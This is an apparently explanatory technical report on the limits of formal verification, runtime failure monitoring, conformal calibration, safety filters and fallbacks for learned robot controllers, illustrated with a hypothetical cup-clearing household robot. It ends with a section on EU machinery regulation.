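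If the robot is safe whenever $u$ is at most 1.8, the bound of 2 is too loose to prove it safe, even though it is. In the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, Landers and Doryab (2023) describe such methods as sound but incomplete: their proofs are always correct, but they can fail to prove a property that holds. Splitting the input range helps by tightening the bounds. With $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5, the bound on $u$ is [−0.5, 1], and with $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1 it is [−0.25, 1.75]. Both upper limits are below 1.8, which proves the robot safe.

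Other methods track how the terms depend on each other, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. Exact methods split each ReLU into two cases, one for negative input and one for positive. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a network with 100 ReLUs could have about $10^{30}$.

### Following the bounds around the control loop

A robot's network runs many times in one attempt, and each run starts from the result of the last. Suppose the robot nudges a cup towards a mark, and each nudge removes half the remaining error $e$:

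$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.5\,e_t$$

If the error starts between −10 and 10 mm, the nudge is between −5 and 5 mm. Interval bounds again treat the two as unrelated, so they allow an error of 10 mm together with a 5 mm nudge in the wrong direction:

| Nudges | Interval bound on the error | True largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 15 mm | 5 mm |
| 2 | 22.5 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 5 | 76 mm | 0.3 mm |
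| 10 | 577 mm | 0.01 mm |

With each nudge, the cup gets closer to the mark, but the bound on its error grows by half. If the cup would fall at an error of 50 mm, the proof can no longer rule out a fall by the fourth nudge.

*Reachability analysis* is the general name for this kind of calculation. It starts from a set of states, computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the robot is safe from every starting state in the original set. Akinwande and colleagues combine several ways of keeping the sets small:

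- **Splitting.** With 20 starting ranges, each 1 mm wide, the bound after ten nudges is about 29 mm, so the proof succeeds. But if six quantities each need 20 ranges, there are 64 million combinations to check.
- **Symbolic analysis.** The program keeps the formula for several steps instead of just its limits. It can then simplify $e - 0.5e$ to $0.5e$, and the looseness in the nudging example disappears.
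- **Backward analysis.** The program starts from the unsafe states and works out which earlier states could lead to them. If the forward sets avoid all of those, the robot is safe.

Each set of starting states then gets one of three verdicts, which Geng and colleagues call satisfying, violating and unknown. An unknown set may contain both safe and unsafe states, or all its states may be safe but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

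### The images the world may produce

Reachability analysis needs a description of every input the controller might receive. Developers can write down a range for each input if the controller receives positions and speeds, but if it receives images, they would have to specify which combinations of pixels a camera could produce in any home.

Even a tiny image allows too many combinations of pixel values to check one by one. The aircraft controller that Katz and colleagues studied receives 128 pixels. Dividing each pixel's values into just two ranges, light and dark, would give $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, combinations. Nearly all of them would look like random dots, and a network that behaves badly on random dots may still be safe on a runway. Katz and colleagues point out that the developers would have to define all the images that look like a runway, and nobody has a formula for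 that.

Many researchers have avoided the problem by proving a narrower claim, for example that the output hardly changes if each pixel of a given photograph changes slightly. Such a proof would not cover a new tablecloth, which changes many pixels by a large amount.

### A small car steered from laser readings

The problem is easier if simple geometry determines the sensor readings. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tried to verify end-to-end controllers for a one-tenth-scale car that drove down a hallway and around a right-angled corner. Its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, sent out 1,081 rays. The researchers knew where the walls were, so they could calculate each ray's length from the car's position and heading.

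The researchers trained the controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation, then tried to prove that the car would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds from any starting point in a 20 cm-wide strip. They divided the strip into slices of 0.5 cm or less for the analysis. When the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner could hit either of two walls, and the program has to follow both possibilities. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

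With 21 rays, the proof succeeded for 10 of 12 controllers. With 41 rays, the program verified 98 of 100 slices for one controller, averaging more than three hours per slice, and couldn't finish the other two slices within 24 hours. With 61 rays, it didn't finish for either controller. The practical limit was about 40 rays, less than 4% of the sensor's full output.

The researchers then ran each of the twelve 21-ray controllers ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions, and ten more times after covering most of its reflective surfaces. A run was safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

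| Controllers | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with a proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Cars whose controllers had been proved safe still crashed because of their LiDAR readings. A ray that bounces off a shiny surface may not return, and the reading is then the same as if there were no wall. The model used in the proof left out reflections, so the proof didn't cover them. In the unmodified hallway, one controller with a proof crashed in all ten runs, while one without a proof was safe in eight.

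Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the hallway resembled the model. The runs in the covered hallway support the model, but they hardly show that the proof distinguished good controllers from bad ones, because the two controllers without a proof did just as well there. How difficult a controller was to verify may be a better indicator of its safety. In the unmodified hallway, the seven controllers that the program could verify in 0.5 cm slices were safe in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for the three that needed smaller slices. However, all three had the same training algorithm, which may explain the difference.

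When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the simulated cars crashed in much the same way as the real ones. The researchers could therefore add a known fault to the model, but they couldn't train a controller to cope with it safely using the algorithms they had.

### A generated view of the runway

An aircraft's camera has no simple geometric formula, so Katz and colleagues trained a network to take its place. The aircraft, a small Cessna in a flight simulator, had a camera on its wing and had to stay near the centre of the runway while taxiing at 5 m/s. The proof had five steps:

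1. The researchers collected 10,000 simulated images, each labelled with the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$.
2. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from the originals. The generator, $G$, receives $p$, $\theta$ and two extra numbers, $z$, which account for other differences between images, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.
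3. They connected the generator to the controller, $\pi$. The combined network computes the steering angle from four numbers instead of 128 pixels:

$$\text{steering} = \pi(G(p, \theta, z))$$

4. They divided the possible values of $p$ and $\theta$ into 16,384 cells, and calculated the smallest and largest steering angle in each cell for any allowed $z$.
5. They used the equations of the aircraft's motion to find which cells it could reach next from each cell. If no sequence of cells leads off the runway, the starting cell is safe.

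The analysis proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting position, as long as its heading error was reasonably small. It also proved that an aircraft starting within 10° of the right heading would get close to the centreline within 16 seconds. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the runway's edge and pointing outwards.

These guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. To check how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. Most were close, but few would have matched exactly, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the training images. Those images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of $z$ because the generator produced flawed images near the ends of the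 range. This made the proof easier but reduced the set of images it covers.

The images were far simpler than a household robot's. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), to make the analysis feasible the researchers had shrunk them from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey and replaced their original generator with a smaller one.

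### Vision-based verification in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to find better substitutes for the camera. Geng and colleagues object that the extra inputs $z$ have no physical meaning. Nobody knows what range they should have, so developers choose a wide one, and the proof then has to cover images that no camera would produce. Their generator has no $z$ and produces exactly one image for each state. On four simulated control tasks, it gave robustness bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a GAN did.

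Akinwande and colleagues reply that a generator with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. For the cup-clearing robot, this would be like assuming that every kitchen has the same lamp and tablecloth. They keep the extra inputs but have each one represent something physical, such as lighting, so that its range describes real conditions. In an emergency-braking task with grey images from a GAN, the best earlier program had left 38% of the starting states unresolved, and theirs resolved all of them. With colour images from their own generator, it resolved more than 80% of the starting states, in a version of the task that had no previously published results.

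A group of starting states counts as "resolved" whether the program proved it safe or found a failure in it. The task is also much simpler than clearing a table, because the car only has to brake. Akinwande and colleagues describe the verification of vision-based controllers as "largely open".

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) replaces the learned generator with a 3D reconstruction of a real scene. It calculates limits on the value of every pixel across a range of camera positions, so it could cover all the places where the cup-clearing robot might park in a kitchen. The developers would first need a scan of that kitchen, which they don't have for a home the robot has never entered.

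Guarantees for robot arms have been weaker. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider large vision layers too computationally demanding to analyse, and the resulting bounds too loose. They instead measure how much the layers' output varies when the camera moves slightly, then calculate how far the policy's actions could vary as a result. Because the measurements are samples, the guarantee is probabilistic. It covers the robot's actions but not their effect on the objects it handles.

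### The assumptions behind a proof

In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) identify three assumptions that proofs about robots and vehicles usually make. All three can be false for the cup-clearing robot:

| Assumption | How it could fail in a home |
|---|---|
| The system knows where the relevant objects are, at least within some margin of error | The cameras don't detect the edge of a glass table |
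| The designers have a complete model of how the robot and everyone around it will act | A child grabs the cup while the arm is lifting it |
| The designers can predict how each action will affect positions and speeds | The tabletop is wet, and the cup slides further than the model predicts |

Their example of a car approaching a stop sign illustrates the first assumption. A car at position $x$ with speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$ can stop before the sign at $m$ if

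$$v^2 \le 2b(m - x)$$

If the cup-clearing robot drives at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², it has to start braking at least 25 cm before the table. The proof is simple, but the robot isn't given its distance from the table and has to estimate it from images. If the cameras detect only a table leg that stands 30 cm behind the glass edge, the robot can brake in time for the leg and still hit the glass.

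Fulton and colleagues still see a use for proofs. They argue that a purely statistical case for safety would need an unrealistic amount of testing, which would have to start again after even a slight change to the system. In their approach, a program locates the safety-relevant objects in each image and blocks actions that would break a proved rule, while the policy still learns end to end. They tested this on an Atari game, and acknowledge that the approach doesn't ensure that the program locates the objects correctly.

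In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry called the wider difficulty the problem of environment modelling. Designers may be unable to list everything in the surroundings that matters, let alone describe how it behaves. If the model includes only cups, tables and light, a proof based on it does not cover what the robot does when a cat is on the table.

van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum, arrange the assumptions in layers: the environment at the bottom, then the hardware, the data and the learning algorithm. A false assumption in one layer can undermine those above it. Steam in a kitchen, for example, could fog the camera, which would make the images unlike the training data and the policy's actions unreliable. The memorandum warns that one violated assumption could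 invalidate the whole analysis, so it recommends stating all of them explicitly.

It also distinguishes proofs about single actions from proofs about sequences of actions. Developers can check a rule such as "never open the gripper in these states" by examining the trained policy alone. To prove anything about a sequence, they need a model of the environment, because without one any action could lead to any state. Like earlier test results, a proof may no longer apply once the robot updates its weights.

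### When the world leaves the model

A proof shows that the robot is safe if the world matches the model. When the world doesn't match, the proof doesn't apply. The robot may still be safe, as most of the cars were in the unmodified hallway, or it may fail every time.

If the proof is correct, every failure comes from conditions outside its model. As with untested conditions, the failure rate can be anything up to the share of use that falls outside the model. The cars with a proof crashed in 36 of 100 runs in the unmodified hallway, so at least 36 of those runs broke some assumption. A proof doesn't show how many homes match its model, so the developers of the cup-clearing robot would still have to visit a random sample of homes to find out.

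Proofs are more useful for requirements that depend on less of the world. A robot's ability to clear a glass table depends on what its cameras show, but keeping its arm speed to 25 cm/s or less depends mainly on the motors, the joint sensors and the program that limits the motor commands, all of which the developers can examine in the factory. If that program limits the speed whatever the policy outputs, a proof of the limit can hold in a kitchen that nobody has modelled, although the limit wouldn't stop the arm from slowly pushing a cup off the table.

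## Monitoring the controller in service and falling back safely

A robot can obey a limit on arm speed in any kitchen and still knock cups off the table. For failures that testing and proofs don't rule out, developers can add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running controller and raises an alarm when failure looks likely or inputs look unfamiliar. After an alarm, the robot switches to a simpler behaviour, called the fallback, such as stopping or calling a person.

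### Five signals and the failures they miss

Most monitors turn one of five signals into a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

| Signal | How the monitor computes it | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | It measures how far the current images, or the policy's internal features, are from recorded ones | Failures in scenes that look familiar, such as a spill from an opaque mug |
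| Disagreement among sampled actions | The policy computes several action chunks from the same image, and the monitor measures how much they differ | Mistakes the policy makes consistently, such as always reaching for the wrong object |
| Internal features that precede failure | A small network learns them from recorded successes and failures | Kinds of failure absent from the recordings |
| Progress towards the goal | A vision-language model or a value function judges how far the task has advanced | Sudden failures, until after they happen, and damage the cameras don't show |
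| Gap between predicted and observed outcomes | A world model predicts the effect of the robot's actions, and the monitor compares this with the new images | Wrong actions that have exactly the predicted effect, such as carrying a cup to the wrong shelf |

Out-of-distribution detection, which watches for unfamiliar input, also causes false alarms, because a new tablecloth is unfamiliar even if it doesn't affect the robot. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one standard measure of unfamiliarity on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. The measure's accuracy fell from 67.0% on familiar tasks to 51.3% on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would score 50%.

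*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitoring signals in simulated kitchens. The VLA carried out five seconds of actions at a time without using new images, while the monitor received every image. The researchers pushed objects or the robot's base, shifted its joints, or moved the objects it needed. An alarm counted as timely if it came after the disturbance and early enough for new actions to save the task.

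| What the monitor watched | False alarms in successful attempts | Failures detected in time | Typical time left to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among sampled actions | 4.9% | 64.8% | 0.9 s |
| The policy's internal features | 5.1% | 68.6% | 1.0 s |
| Gap from a prediction that ignores the robot's actions | 5.3% | 48.6% | 0.6 s |
| Gap from a prediction based on the robot's actions (CheckVLA) | 4.8% | 77.9% | 1.3 s |

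Part of CheckVLA's advantage comes from checking more often. The monitors in the top two rows computed a score only when the policy chose a new chunk, so they couldn't react to anything that happened later. When the researchers updated these scores with every image, timely detection rose to 72.3% and 73.1%, but this required about 380 extra runs of the VLA per attempt, and each score took longer to compute than the time between images.

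Combining the policy's own warning signals with those from the world model helps detect failures, but still misses some. In attempts without added disturbances, 48.4% of the failures had a low warning score from the policy's signals but a high one from the world model. Another 25.2% had low scores from both at the time of measurement.

### Conformal calibration

Developers still have to choose the threshold. Conformal calibration, part of a family of methods called conformal prediction, does this using recorded attempts. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic procedure. Suppose the developers of the cup-clearing robot accept a false alarm in 20% of successful attempts, so $\alpha = 0.2$, and have recorded $N = 9$ successes:

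1. They run the monitor on each recording and keep its highest score.
2. They sort the nine scores: 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.52.
3. They compute which score to use, rounding up: $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$.
4. The eighth smallest score, 0.38, becomes the threshold. In service, the monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.38.

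The highest score in the next successful attempt is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds 0.38 only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 20%. This holds however good or bad the monitor is, but it requires *exchangeability*, which means that the recorded attempts and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. Independent attempts from one distribution meet this condition, but an attempt in a new kitchen generally doesn't.

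Nine recordings are too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate, because $k$ would be 10. The developers would need at least 19. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of recordings they might have collected, so the true rate for a particular threshold varies. Its standard deviation is about 12 percentage points with nine recordings and a 20% target, and about 2 points with 99 recordings and a 5% target.

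A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy this guarantee, since the guarantee covers only false alarms. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, instead limit the share of failures that the monitor misses:

1. A person watches the robot and stops any attempt that becomes unsafe. The system stores the robot's state at that moment.
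2. For each stored state, the system computes the distance to the nearest other stored state.
3. It sorts these distances and takes the $k$-th smallest as the radius $r$, with $k$ computed as before from the accepted miss rate $\epsilon$.
4. In service, the monitor raises an alarm when the current state is within $r$ of any stored state.

On average, at most a share $\epsilon$ of unsafe attempts then passes without an alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm would satisfy this guarantee, so developers have to measure false alarms separately. The alarm may also come only when the person would have stopped the robot. Developers can get an earlier warning by storing the state from a few steps before each failure.

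The method can use features computed from images instead of the full state. A person judged that a camera-guided drone would miss a gate in 45 of 200 simulated flights. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit over repeated splits of these flights into calibration and test sets.

### How a shift weakens the guarantee

In a new home, the robot may fail in states unlike the stored ones. Let $d$ be the *total variation distance* between the failure states in calibration and those in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Feldman and colleagues use an earlier result on conformal prediction to show that

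$$\text{miss rate} \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}\left(2d - d^2\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $N = 100$, the limit rises from 5% to about 24% when $d = 0.1$ and to about 55% when $d = 0.3$. Recording more failures in the old kitchens doesn't help, because $N/(N+1)$ is already close to 1.

This is a worst case, and a simpler argument gives a tighter upper limit. The developers fix the alarm region before the robot enters the new home, so by the definition of $d$, the probability that a failure falls outside it can rise by at most $d$. The miss rate is therefore at most $\epsilon + d$, or 15% in this example, which is still three times the original limit.

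The distance $d$ depends only on where the robot fails, as described by the monitor's features. If the same kinds of failure occur in new proportions, $d$ is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. For example, if slips fall from 60% of failures to 50% and collisions rise from 40% to 50%, $d$ is at most 0.1.

The bound is the same for this change as for a new kind of failure that makes up 10% of the total, but the practical effects can be very different. Feldman and colleagues calibrated a monitor for a 5% miss rate on 25 simulated drone crashes. When those crashes included collisions with both groups of pillars in the room, the miss rate stayed near 5% as the mix of collisions changed. When they left out one group, it rose significantly as collisions with that group became more common.

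### Assuming a limit on the shift

Robust conformal methods set the threshold to allow for an assumed maximum shift. If the developers assume that $d$ is at most 0.1 and want to miss no more than 15% of failures, they calibrate the threshold to miss no more than 5%. To miss no more than 10%, they would have to calibrate for zero misses, which they can guarantee only by raising an alarm in every state.

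The developers could instead assume a bound on the density ratio, introduced earlier as a measure of how far a policy goes beyond its data. If no kind of failure state is more than $C$ times as common in use as in calibration, the miss rate is at most $C\epsilon$. With $C = 2$ and a target miss rate of 5%, they calibrate for 2.5%, which takes at least 39 recorded failures. This guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of failure, because their density ratio is infinite. Both methods also enlarge the alarm region, which causes more false alarms.

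It is hard to know what limit to assume, because the relevant failures happen in homes the robot hasn't entered and distances between distributions of camera images are very hard to estimate from samples. The developers could calibrate in some homes, measure the miss rate in others, and base the limit on the worst result, but this works only if the next home resembles the ones they tried. Feldman and colleagues also describe a statistical check in service, which compares each new failure with the recorded ones and accumulates evidence of a shift. It detects a shift only after the robot has failed several times.

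### Recent monitors under unfamiliar conditions

Liu and colleagues tested CheckVLA on disturbances absent from its training. They left one kind of disturbance out of the training data at a time, retrained the monitor, and recalibrated it on ordinary successful runs. The share of failures detected in time fell from 76–80% to 69–71%, while false alarms stayed at about 5% and about 1.1 seconds remained for recovery. The monitor therefore kept most of its performance, although all the disturbances were similar, sudden physical changes. On 186 failures that occurred without any added disturbance, it detected 70.4% in time.

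Liu and colleagues then made harmless changes without recalibrating. False alarms rose from 4.8% to 6.5% on average, and to 7.4% when something briefly blocked part of the view. A version trained without harmless changes raised false alarms in 14.8% of these attempts. They acknowledge that their 5% guarantee doesn't cover distribution shift. All these results come from simulation.

Monitors that use the policy's internal features have also been run on a real arm. *SAFE* (2025) introduced one that learns from successful and failed attempts and works on tasks it has not seen. According to Park and colleagues, SAFE labels every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, even if the robot grasped the object perfectly and dropped it only at the end. Their own method, Hide-and-Seek, compares only the most suspicious moments. If $s_t$ is the monitor's score and $m$ a chosen margin, training minimises

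$$\max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{failure}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

The highest score in a failed attempt must therefore exceed the highest score in a successful one by the margin. A second training term raises the scores after the sharpest increase in a failed attempt and lowers the scores before it.

For unfamiliar tasks, the table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. LogpZO is a measure of unfamiliarity from the 2025 failure detector FAIL-Detect.

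| Test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE, better version | LogpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, cube tasks | 91.4% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Real arm, kitchen tasks | 97.2% | 87.8% | 83.7% |
| LIBERO simulation, OpenVLA | 83.4% | 77.5% | 54.5% |
| LIBERO simulation, π0 | 89.2% | 80.1% | 68.1% |
| VLABench simulation, π0.5 | 71.3% | 64.1% | 67.4% |

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 5.6 points at 97.2% and 57 points at 71.3%. The higher total would make the monitor almost useless in a home. Developers therefore can't assume that a good result on one set of tasks will carry over to another. These tests also changed the task, so they are weak evidence about a change of home.

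On the unfamiliar LIBERO tasks, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarms before the failure began, by an average of 2% of the attempt's length with OpenVLA and 5% with π0, or 0.6 and 1.6 seconds in a 30-second attempt. The better version of SAFE raised its alarms after the failure began, by 27% of the attempt's length with OpenVLA and 5% with π0. The shortest of these times are uncertain because an AI model, GPT-5.2, estimated from video when each failure began. Park and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on familiar tasks, and they note that the false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately on unfamiliar ones.

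### Alarms per day

Suppose the cup-clearing robot clears five tables a day with six cups each, and would move 98% of the cups successfully. That makes 29.4 successful moves a day, each of which could trigger a false alarm:

| False-alarm rate per cup | False alarms per robot per day | In a fleet of 1,000 robots | Fewest recorded successes for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9 | 5,880 | 4 |
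| 5% | 1.5 | 1,470 | 19 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 294 | 99 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 147 | 199 |

The robot would also fail with 0.6 cups a day. A monitor that detects 78% of failures would catch 0.47 failures a day, so at a 5% false-alarm rate, about three in four alarms would be false. If a remote operator needs two minutes for each alarm, the fleet would need about 65 hours of operator work a day. A higher alarm threshold reduces this work, but the monitor misses more failures.

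The unit of the false-alarm rate matters too. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 200 checks during a 20-second move, or 6,000 a day if the robot makes 30 such moves. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the owner would get an average of six a day.

### Safety filters

A safety filter doesn't wait for an alarm. It checks every command and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command:

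$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \lVert a' - \pi(o,g) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} \in \mathcal{S}$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the states from which the robot can still avoid harm. With the brakes and the stopping rule from the previous section, a robot 15 cm from a table can stop in time from at most 0.77 m/s. The filter would reduce a command of 1 m/s to that speed and leave a command of 0.5 m/s unchanged. Like a proof based on the same rule, the filter can fail at a glass edge. It also prevents only the kinds of harm that its designers described.

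A *Lyapunov density model*, an idea from 2022, can serve as a filter that keeps the robot in familiar situations. A simple check of whether an action is common in the training data isn't enough, because a common action can lead somewhere unfamiliar. Reaching between two tall vases may look like an ordinary reach, for example, while no demonstration shows how to pull a cup back out. The model therefore looks ahead. With $p(x,a)$ for how densely the data cover a state and action, and $x'$ for the state that follows,

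$$G(x,a) = \min\left(p(x,a),\; \max_{a'} G(x',a')\right)$$

$G$ is the lowest density the robot will encounter if it stays in the most familiar situations it can from then on. If the filter allows only actions with $G$ above a limit, there will always be at least one allowed action at the next step. This holds only if the density and the predicted next state are accurate, and both are hard to estimate from images. In an unfamiliar kitchen, there may be no allowed action even at the start, and the robot then needs a fallback.

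### Switching controllers

The simplest response to an alarm is to run the same policy again with the latest images, as CheckVLA does. In attempts without added disturbances, this raised success from 61.4% to 68.9%, though it spoiled 2.7% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Rerunning the policy can't help if the policy lacks the necessary skill. In a sample of 140 disturbed attempts that still failed, the alarm came late or not at all in 31.4%, and in another 23.6% the task could no longer be completed by the time the new actions could start.

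Feldman and colleagues simulated a drone that planned its path without knowing about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of flights. They then added a monitor that checked the planned path and switched to a backup controller if the path entered the alarm region. The backup controller steered the drone towards the nearest recorded safe flight. With this system, the drone crashed in 14% of flights.

When the original controller instead had to avoid the alarm region at all times, it still crashed in 32% of flights. The drone now flew different paths and hit obstacle corners, where it had rarely crashed before, so the recorded crashes no longer represented its failures. This shift doesn't happen if the original controller runs unchanged until an alarm goes off. The backup needs recordings of safe flights nearby, and a household robot wouldn't have comparable recordings on its first day in a new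 home.

### When stopping is dangerous

The cup-clearing robot stands on a stable wheeled base, so it can usually stop safely if its gripper is empty. A balancing robot can't. If its motors switch off while it leans by a small angle $\theta_0$, the lean grows roughly as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

where $l$ is the height of its centre of mass and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². With $l = 0.9$ m, a lean of 2° reaches 20° in about 0.9 seconds. Locking the joints doesn't help, because the robot then can't shift its weight or take a step. A humanoid such as Figure's, which has a separate balance layer, could stop its arms and keep that layer running, provided the fault is somewhere else.

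If a robot holding a hot pan freezes, someone may bump into the pan, and if it cuts the power, the arm may drop. It needs to put the pan down on a surface that can take the heat, but finding one requires the cameras, which may have triggered the alarm. Without using the cameras, it could return the pan to the stove by retracing its recorded joint positions, as long as nobody has stepped into its path.

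The right fallback therefore depends on what the robot is doing, and developers have to choose it in advance:

| Situation of the cup-clearing robot | Fallback |
|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | Stop |
| The gripper holds a cup just above the table | Lower it slowly until the arm senses contact, then let go |
| The robot is driving with a cup | Brake gently, hold the cup upright and call a person |

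A person can't replace these automatic steps. CheckVLA's alarms typically left 1.3 seconds to recover, which is far too little time for a remote operator to understand the scene and take over, so the robot first has to reach a state in which it can wait for the operator.

The fallback can also fail. Suppose the robot would drop 2% of cups without a monitor, the monitor detects 78% of these failures in time with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the fallback itself drops one cup in ten. The share of dropped cups is then

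$$0.02 \times 0.22 \;+\; 0.02 \times 0.78 \times 0.1 \;+\; 0.98 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \;\approx\; 1.1\%$$

The monitor almost halves the number of dropped cups, but nearly half of the remaining drops follow false alarms, when the robot would otherwise have delivered the cup safely.

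## Deciding on release and keeping the evidence current

To decide whether the cup-clearing robot is ready for sale, the developers have to weigh the results of trials, searches and proofs together with the record of the monitor, which almost halves the number of dropped cups. Engineers do this in an assurance case, a document that states a claim about a system, breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each.

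### An assurance case for the cup-clearing robot

The main claim has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, the developers might claim that in homes within the operating conditions, the robot drops or breaks a cup at no more than 2% of tables and injures nobody. They argue that this follows from five smaller claims:

| | Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operating-conditions sheet lists everything in a home that affects the robot | A survey of homes and the developers' judgement | Assumption |
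| 2 | Under the listed conditions, the robot drops or breaks a cup at no more than 2% of tables | One failure at 300 tables, each in a different randomly chosen home, for a 95% upper limit of 1.6% | Trials |
| 3 | No combination of listed conditions makes failure far more likely | A search in simulation, with checks on a real robot | Search |
| 4 | The arm never moves faster than 25 cm/s | A proof about the program that limits the motor commands | Proof |
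| 5 | If an attempt starts to go wrong, the robot reaches a safe state | The monitor's detection rate and tests of each fallback | Monitoring |

Claim 4 depends least on claim 1, while claims 2 and 3 depend on it heavily because the developers drew their test homes from the listed conditions and searched only the listed factors.

### How a reviewer attacks the case

A reviewer looks for ways a claim could be false even if its evidence is correct. The proof behind claim 4 leaves an obvious gap, because an arm that keeps to 25 cm/s can still injure a child by tipping over hot coffee. The developers need a further claim about hot drinks, with its own evidence.

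The reviewer would ask whether the developers also used the 300 homes in the trials to choose the policy, and whether they changed the weights after the trials. The reviewer would also ask what the simulator used for the search leaves out. If it gives every table constant friction, the search can't have found failures on wet tables.

The monitor may fail at the same moments as the policy, so multiplying their failure rates can understate how often failures go undetected. Suppose the policy fails at 2% of tables and the monitor detects 78% of failures in time. Multiplying 2% by the remaining 22% gives undetected failures at 0.44% of tables. But if half of the policy's failures come from glare, and glare also blinds the monitor, the rate is 1% from glare plus 0.22% from other causes, or 1.22%, nearly three times as high.

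Claim 1 is the hardest to defend. Roy and colleagues suggest calling a system truly autonomous when it can work for so long that almost every prior assumption is eventually violated. By that standard, no sheet stays complete for the life of a household robot, so the reviewer should ask how incomplete it is. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to predict unseen species, gives a rough answer:

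$$\text{new conditions expected in the next home} \approx \frac{\text{conditions found in exactly one home}}{\text{homes inspected}}$$

Suppose inspectors visit 300 random homes and note every relevant condition missing from the sheet. If 12 of these conditions each appear in only one home, the next home should contain an average of about 0.04 new ones. After the developers add everything the inspectors found, up to one home in 25 would still contain an unlisted condition. By the earlier bound for untested conditions, those homes could add as much as 4 percentage points to the failure rate, which would invalidate the 2% claim. The estimate also excludes anything an inspector wouldn't notice, such as an unusually slippery varnish.

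### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It may not cover the cup-clearing robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, but it is unclear from the text whether a mobile robot with an arm is a household appliance.

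For machines that the Regulation does cover, an outside body must assess any safety component or embedded system "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that this assessment is compulsory.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that updates its weights in a customer's kitchen seems to qualify, but one with frozen weights might not. Cristal Standards (2025) describes considerable debate over the term among AI practitioners and lawyers.

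A "safety function" carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. For a robot arm that moves cups, stopping when a child reaches in is a safety function, but moving the cups isn't. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, draws a similar line by excluding AI intended solely for automation or convenience. This distinction is hard to apply to an end-to-end controller because, if nothing else on the robot stops the arm, the policy that moves the cups also protects the child. Developers who use a separate, hand-written program to stop the arm have a better argument that the policy needs no outside assessment.

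The Regulation also restricts learning after sale. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must enable a log of safety software versions that covers the five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

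The European Union asks for much less on training data. If an autonomous machine's safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the manufacturer must describe, "where appropriate", the system's limitations and the data, testing and validation behind it. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that the data cover the operating conditions.

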